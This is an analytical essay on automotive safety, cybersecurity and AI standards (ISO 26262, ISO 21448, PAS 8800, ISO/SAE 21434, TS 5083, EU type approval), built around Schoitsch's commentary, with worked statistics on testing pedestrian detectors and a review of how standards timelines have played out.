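The main objection to PAS 8800 is that a manufacturer could follow it carefully and still produce a network that misses too many pedestrians. ISO more or less concedes this, explaining that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for the document to give detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. The document concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not cover specific methods in detail, including deep neural networks, the technology Schoitsch singled out.

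His 2022 statement is therefore only partly out of date. Engineers now have a published process for developing and assessing these components, but no generally accepted pass-or-fail test for a network. More practical help may come from ISO/AWI TR 25016, a technical report on applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Work on it began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

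The reply to the objection is that the process must produce an argument for each product, and this argument can include measured error rates. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. If it misses none in about 30,000 encounters, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below this limit, by the same reasoning as for deaths per kilometre.

That is feasible, but the encounters have to be independent. Thirty frames of one person crossing the road count as one encounter. The encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet, since results from 30,000 pedestrians in Californian sunshine are weak evidence of how the car will perform in an Austrian winter. No statistical formula can establish that resemblance, so the developers have to argue for it in the safety case. Retraining changes the network, so the old result no longer applies directly,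 though it may still provide some indirect evidence.

Measuring several sensors separately, as BMW did, can reduce the number of encounters required. But this helps little if two cameras use the same network, because they are likely to miss the same people.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how a team might connect such measurements to the risk of the whole vehicle. They derive requirements for the component that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. It should classify the location correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours, and calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system has to alert the driver and begin slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

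They present these figures as a proof of concept, and the figures need some work. At five classifications a second, there are 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other requirement allows one. Either the stricter requirement makes the accuracy requirement redundant, or the two count errors differently and the developers would have to explain how.

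The team then compares the results with an acceptable risk for the vehicle, for which Abbaspour and colleagues suggest one undesired event per million kilometres. If tests show a higher rate, the team tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. A higher threshold will probably also cause more unnecessary alerts. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one every 1,000 km, so at most one in a thousand of these errors may lead to an undesired event. To show that, the team has to test how the rest of the car and its driver respond when the perception is wrong.

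## What else is in his map of the standards, and how has it held up?

A cyberattack can also make a car dangerous. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, and ISO 26262 leaves them mostly to other standards. Schoitsch's overviews therefore also cover cybersecurity, software updates, complete automated driving systems, type approval and ethics.

### The hacked Jeep

His best-known example in 2016 was a 2015 demonstration in which two hackers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* reporter was driving it. The reporter knew an attack was coming, but not how far it would go. As Schoitsch tells it, the hackers began with the ventilation, radio and wipers, put a photo of themselves on the display, and then interfered with the speed, brakes and steering.

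Schoitsch blamed weaknesses of this kind on incomplete separation between the systems that control the car and those for entertainment, communication and maintenance. An attacker can then use a radio with no ASIL to reach brakes developed to ASIL D.

A safety team would already list loss of braking as a hazard, but its usual remedies may not stop an attacker. A second, identical brake controller helps against random hardware failures because both are unlikely to fail at once, but an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the other. The exposure rating is also less useful, since an attacker can wait until the car is going fast.

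This is the case for co-engineering, in which safety and security engineers work together and resolve conflicts between their requirements. Remote software updates show why they need to. The security team wants to fix a vulnerability quickly, while the safety team has to make sure that no car needs to brake in the middle of an update. Schoitsch pointed out that waiting until the car is stationary is not enough, because a car stopped in traffic may have to move again immediately. In 2020 he and Schmittner described plans for an update system that would first check the vehicle's state, its energy supply and the user's consent, then restrict driving during the update and run self-tests afterwards.

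### One standard or two?

Austria proposed that ISO 26262 cover the interface between safety and security, and a task group wrote contributions on it. The 2018 edition requires communication channels between safety teams and related disciplines. It also gives guidance on working with cybersecurity, but not on how to secure a car.

In 2016, ISO had two proposals for a cybersecurity standard, one from Germany and one from SAE, and wanted to merge them into one. By Schoitsch's account, the German side leaned towards an independent cybersecurity standard that did not consider the effects on safety. SAE wanted a combined process for safety-relevant systems, following the ISO 26262 life cycle, and a separate process for matters such as privacy.

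The Austrian group from AIT voted to merge the proposals but wanted the result to follow SAE's approach. In its comment, the group called it "of utmost importance to consider safety in the cybersecurity process" and named safe vehicles as the primary goal. It also voted against German leadership and asked that the US organise the first meeting. This was a national position, not Schoitsch's alone, though it agrees with the rest of his paper.

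There is a good case for a separate security standard, and some of Schoitsch's own examples support it. In January 2016 the security researcher Troy Hunt told Nissan that outsiders could access the charging, climate control and driving history of its electric Leaf. Nissan switched the service off a month later. Reading someone's driving history is a serious breach of privacy, but a safety analysis would have given it little attention because it doesn't cause a crash. Schoitsch also noted that the probabilistic integrity levels of IEC 61508 do not apply to security. Attackers also keep finding new methods after a car has been sold, so security needs more work during operation, as the AIT group conceded in its comment.

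The compromise was a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which ISO wrote jointly with SAE and describes as complementary to ISO 26262. Its procedure applies to both the Jeep and the Leaf. Engineers identify what an attacker might manipulate, such as the messages that command the brakes, and work out what harm could follow and by what route. They rate the harm in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and estimate how feasible the attack is. From these ratings they determine the risk and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept it.

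Safety and security teams may not work together even when they share a procedure. In 2020, Schoitsch and Schmittner reported that a survey from the EU research project SECREDAS had found that standards linking safety and security engineering were not widely used. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434, so practice may have improved.

The standard also still lacks a settled counterpart to the ASIL. According to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), engineers have worked since 2016 on a cybersecurity assurance level, which is meant to match the rigour of the work to the need. In 2022, Schoitsch listed this among the topics that the first edition did not cover in detail because it had to be ready in time for a UN regulation.

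### UN rules for security and updates

That regulation is UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to have a management system for cybersecurity. Regulation 156 requires one for software updates. Unlike ISO standards, both are binding in the countries that apply them. Schoitsch stresses that manufacturers have to include their whole supply chain. ISO therefore also produced a guideline for auditors, PAS 5112, under Schmittner's leadership. ISO is now turning it into a technical specification, *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*.

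UN regulators had already drafted rules for software updates when ISO started work on its own standard, ISO 24089. ISO started it because the draft's requirements were very general and engineers needed a common interpretation. One aim of the UN rules is to keep track of which software version is in each car. This matters for machine learning because a manufacturer that retrains a pedestrian detector has to send the new weights to its cars as an update.

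### From a white paper to TS 5083

In 2019 eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, published the white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*. Its principles require a car, among other things, to recognise its own limits, ask the driver to take over in good time, and carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk if the driver does not respond.

ISO used the white paper as the basis for a technical report, ISO/TR 4804. Schoitsch took part in the first meeting, in Paris in February 2020, where the experts discussed terms at length. They replaced "fail operational" with "fail degraded". They also wanted to distinguish a planned reduction in performance, such as a car slowing down in fog, from one caused by a failure.

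ISO then began to develop TR 4804 into a technical specification, TS 5083, which could set requirements. ISO describes TS 5083 as guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and 4 systems and on maintaining their safety in use.

Schoitsch called this post-deployment safety an essential contribution. He wrote that it differs from the functional safety standards for conventional vehicles because developers also have to learn from incidents in the field. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* covers operation, service and decommissioning, and ISO 21448 has had its own clause on operation since 2022. But he is right that automated driving adds a need to learn from incidents. A workshop can replace a worn-out sensor without changing the design, but if a robotaxi meets a situation that its developers never considered, they may have to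 change the software, the tests or the ODD of the entire fleet.

TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published. A robotaxi company that was running a service by then can use the guidance, but its existing cars don't violate TS 5083 if they don't follow it.

### What a manufacturer must show in the EU

Type approval is the official certification that a vehicle type meets the regulations and may be sold. The EU set out the procedure for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426, which Schoitsch summarised a few months after it appeared. The regulation covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

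The manufacturer has to describe the system and show how it drives within its ODD, what it does in critical traffic situations, and how it reaches a safe state after a failure. The authorities then assess the safety concept, audit the manufacturer's safety management and run tests. Separate rules set out how to judge whether simulations are credible.

Schoitsch considers in-service reporting, which starts after approval, very important. The manufacturer must notify the authorities and the European Commission of safety-critical occurrences without delay. Depending on the type of occurrence, it must also submit a report within a month, include the occurrence in an annual report, or both.

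Newly discovered safety-relevant scenarios are also reportable. Suppose a driverless shuttle is slow to recognise a child on a sledge but stops in time. Its developers have found what ISO 21448 calls an unknown scenario. If the authorities share this information, other manufacturers can check their own cars for the same problem.

Schoitsch, who was inside the process, concluded that the regulation covers all the important topics raised by carmakers and by the ISO group behind TS 5083. His conclusion concerns only the choice of topics, and a regulation can cover simulation without specifying how much is enough. The regulation also does not cover every system that TS 5083 does. BMW's traffic-jam system, for instance, needs a driver in reserve, so it is not a fully automated vehicle and comes under a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

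The rules have continued to grow. The UN working party on automated vehicles, which heard a presentation on the plans for TS 5083 in 2021, has since drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but most of its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore still deals mainly with the type-approval authority.

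### A positive balance of risks

In 2016 Schoitsch raised the familiar ethical question of whether a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody may be programmed to hit an older person rather than a younger one. In June 2017 a German government commission prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also said that genuine dilemmas between one life and another cannot be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way.

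Schoitsch and Schmittner summarised the commission's 20 principles in 2020. The one closest to engineering is that authorities may license automated systems only if there is a positive balance of risks, meaning less harm overall than with human drivers. The white paper has the same goal. This balance compares totals, so a car that prevents ten deaths but causes two that would not have happened with a human driver would meet the condition. The commission also gave the protection of individuals precedence over utilitarian considerations, so the total cannot be the only test.

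The commission said systems that keep learning while they drive may be acceptable if they make driving safer, but only if they do not undermine the safety requirements. This is a strict condition for a neural network whose weights keep changing. The commission also advised companies to give relevant scenarios to a central catalogue at a neutral body. The EU's reporting rules share that purpose, but they require reports to an authority, not a catalogue that every developer can use.

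Schoitsch connects these principles with public acceptance. He and Schmittner wrote that the ethical rules address acceptance and that most of the white paper's principles fit those rules well. In 2022 he called technical safety, security and privacy essential for acceptance, along with avoiding ethical, environmental and social harm. His 2016 observation that a single death shook trust in automated driving gives this view some support. But acceptance is poor evidence of safety. The driver at Williston trusted Autopilot too much, and people may also reject a system that would save lives.

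### Why the documents take years

An ISO standard begins with a proposal, which needs a vote and, as a rule, five countries willing to send experts. A working group then writes a draft, and the national committees comment on it, sometimes several times. A draft international standard (DIS) then goes out for a 12-week ballot. It passes if at least 75% of the members casting a vote approve, according to ISO (2026). The final ballot allows only editorial comments. About five years after publication, the members begin a review to decide whether to revise the standard.

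Developing standards is slow because each country has one vote, decisions need consensus, and comments run to hundreds of pages. Schoitsch presents this more as a fact to plan for than as a complaint. Some groups met by video every week or two, at five in the morning or from eleven at night until three, depending on where the leader lived. He warned that a standard can take longer than the research project that contributes to it. His longest experience was with IEC 61508, which took more than ten years.

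His expectations were usually close, but sometimes early:

| Document | What he wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, second edition | Expected in 2018 (written in 2016) | Published in December 2018 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, first edition | Planned for the end of 2020 (written with Schmittner in 2020) | Published in August 2021 |
| ISO 24089 | Already published (written in December 2022) | Published in 2023 |
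| TS 5083 | Possible in 2024 (written in December 2022) | Published in April 2025 |

TS 5083 was thus at least four months late, which is not much for a document that many countries had to agree on.

In 2022 he gave no date for the third edition of ISO 26262, and other sources disagree about when it will appear. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by a certification company, predicted a release in 2027. The ballot on the Draft International Standard opened on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's entries for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*. A twelve-week ballot would close on 6 January 2027, so the vote is still open in early December. The second edition had already reached this stage when Schoitsch wrote about it in 2016, and took about two more years to appear. At the same pace, the third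 would come out in late 2028, so 2027 looks optimistic.

The revision of ISO 21448 is further behind. The working group began studying a first draft on 3 July 2026, according to the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

Schoitsch's 2022 report misnumbers the editions of the cybersecurity standard, which could mislead readers about how mature it is. He called ISO/SAE 21434:2021 the second edition and its planned revision the third, but ISO lists the 2021 text as edition 1. He had just mentioned the second edition of ISO 26262, so he may have carried the number over. He also wrote that the process of updating ISO/SAE 21434 had started, but only preparatory projects had begun, and these later delayed the revision itself. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, expected drafting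 to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, so the second edition is unlikely before 2029.

### Too many documents?

One could object that these standards are hard to apply because too many of them overlap, most cost money, and the industry writes them for itself.

Schoitsch says that avoiding duplication and contradiction was a main concern and that the groups avoided critical overlap. An advisory group surveyed the standards relevant to automated driving and recommended coordination between committees. The convenor of ISO 21448 led a team that linked it to the revision of ISO 26262. The teams writing TS 5083 set up task forces to handle topics that overlapped between them. The main boundary has also held, since the draft third edition of ISO 26262 still excludes nominal performance and leaves it to SOTIF.

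The standards can still be hard to use together even if they don't contradict each other. For example, a small company that makes a pedestrian detector for a robotaxi needs ISO 26262 for the chip, ISO 21448 for detection problems in low sun, PAS 8800 for the training data, TS 5083 for the driving system, ISO/SAE 21434 for cyberattacks and ISO 24089 for updates. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the company retrains it, the change may affect its work under most of these standards. Because the committees divided the subject among separate documents, the company has to combine that work into one safety case.

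The price of the standards is a smaller problem for a carmaker than for a start-up or an outside critic. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs each for ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 and TS 5083, and sells ISO 26262 in separate parts. EU and UN regulations are free to read, but anyone who wants to check how a manufacturer met them may also need the standards. ISO (2021) supplied the draft of ISO 21448 for a UN meeting, but even the UN's experts received it as a password-protected file.

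The charge that industry writes its own rules is partly true. Eleven companies wrote the text that TS 5083 is based on. But they also know the technology best, and national committees could comment on the drafts and vote against them. The bigger limit on outside influence is the time it takes. Schoitsch calls participation very demanding, and Krzeszewski appealed in his talk for experienced volunteers. Free copies would let more people criticise the standards, but changing them would still take years of meetings that few people outside large companies and research institutes can attend.
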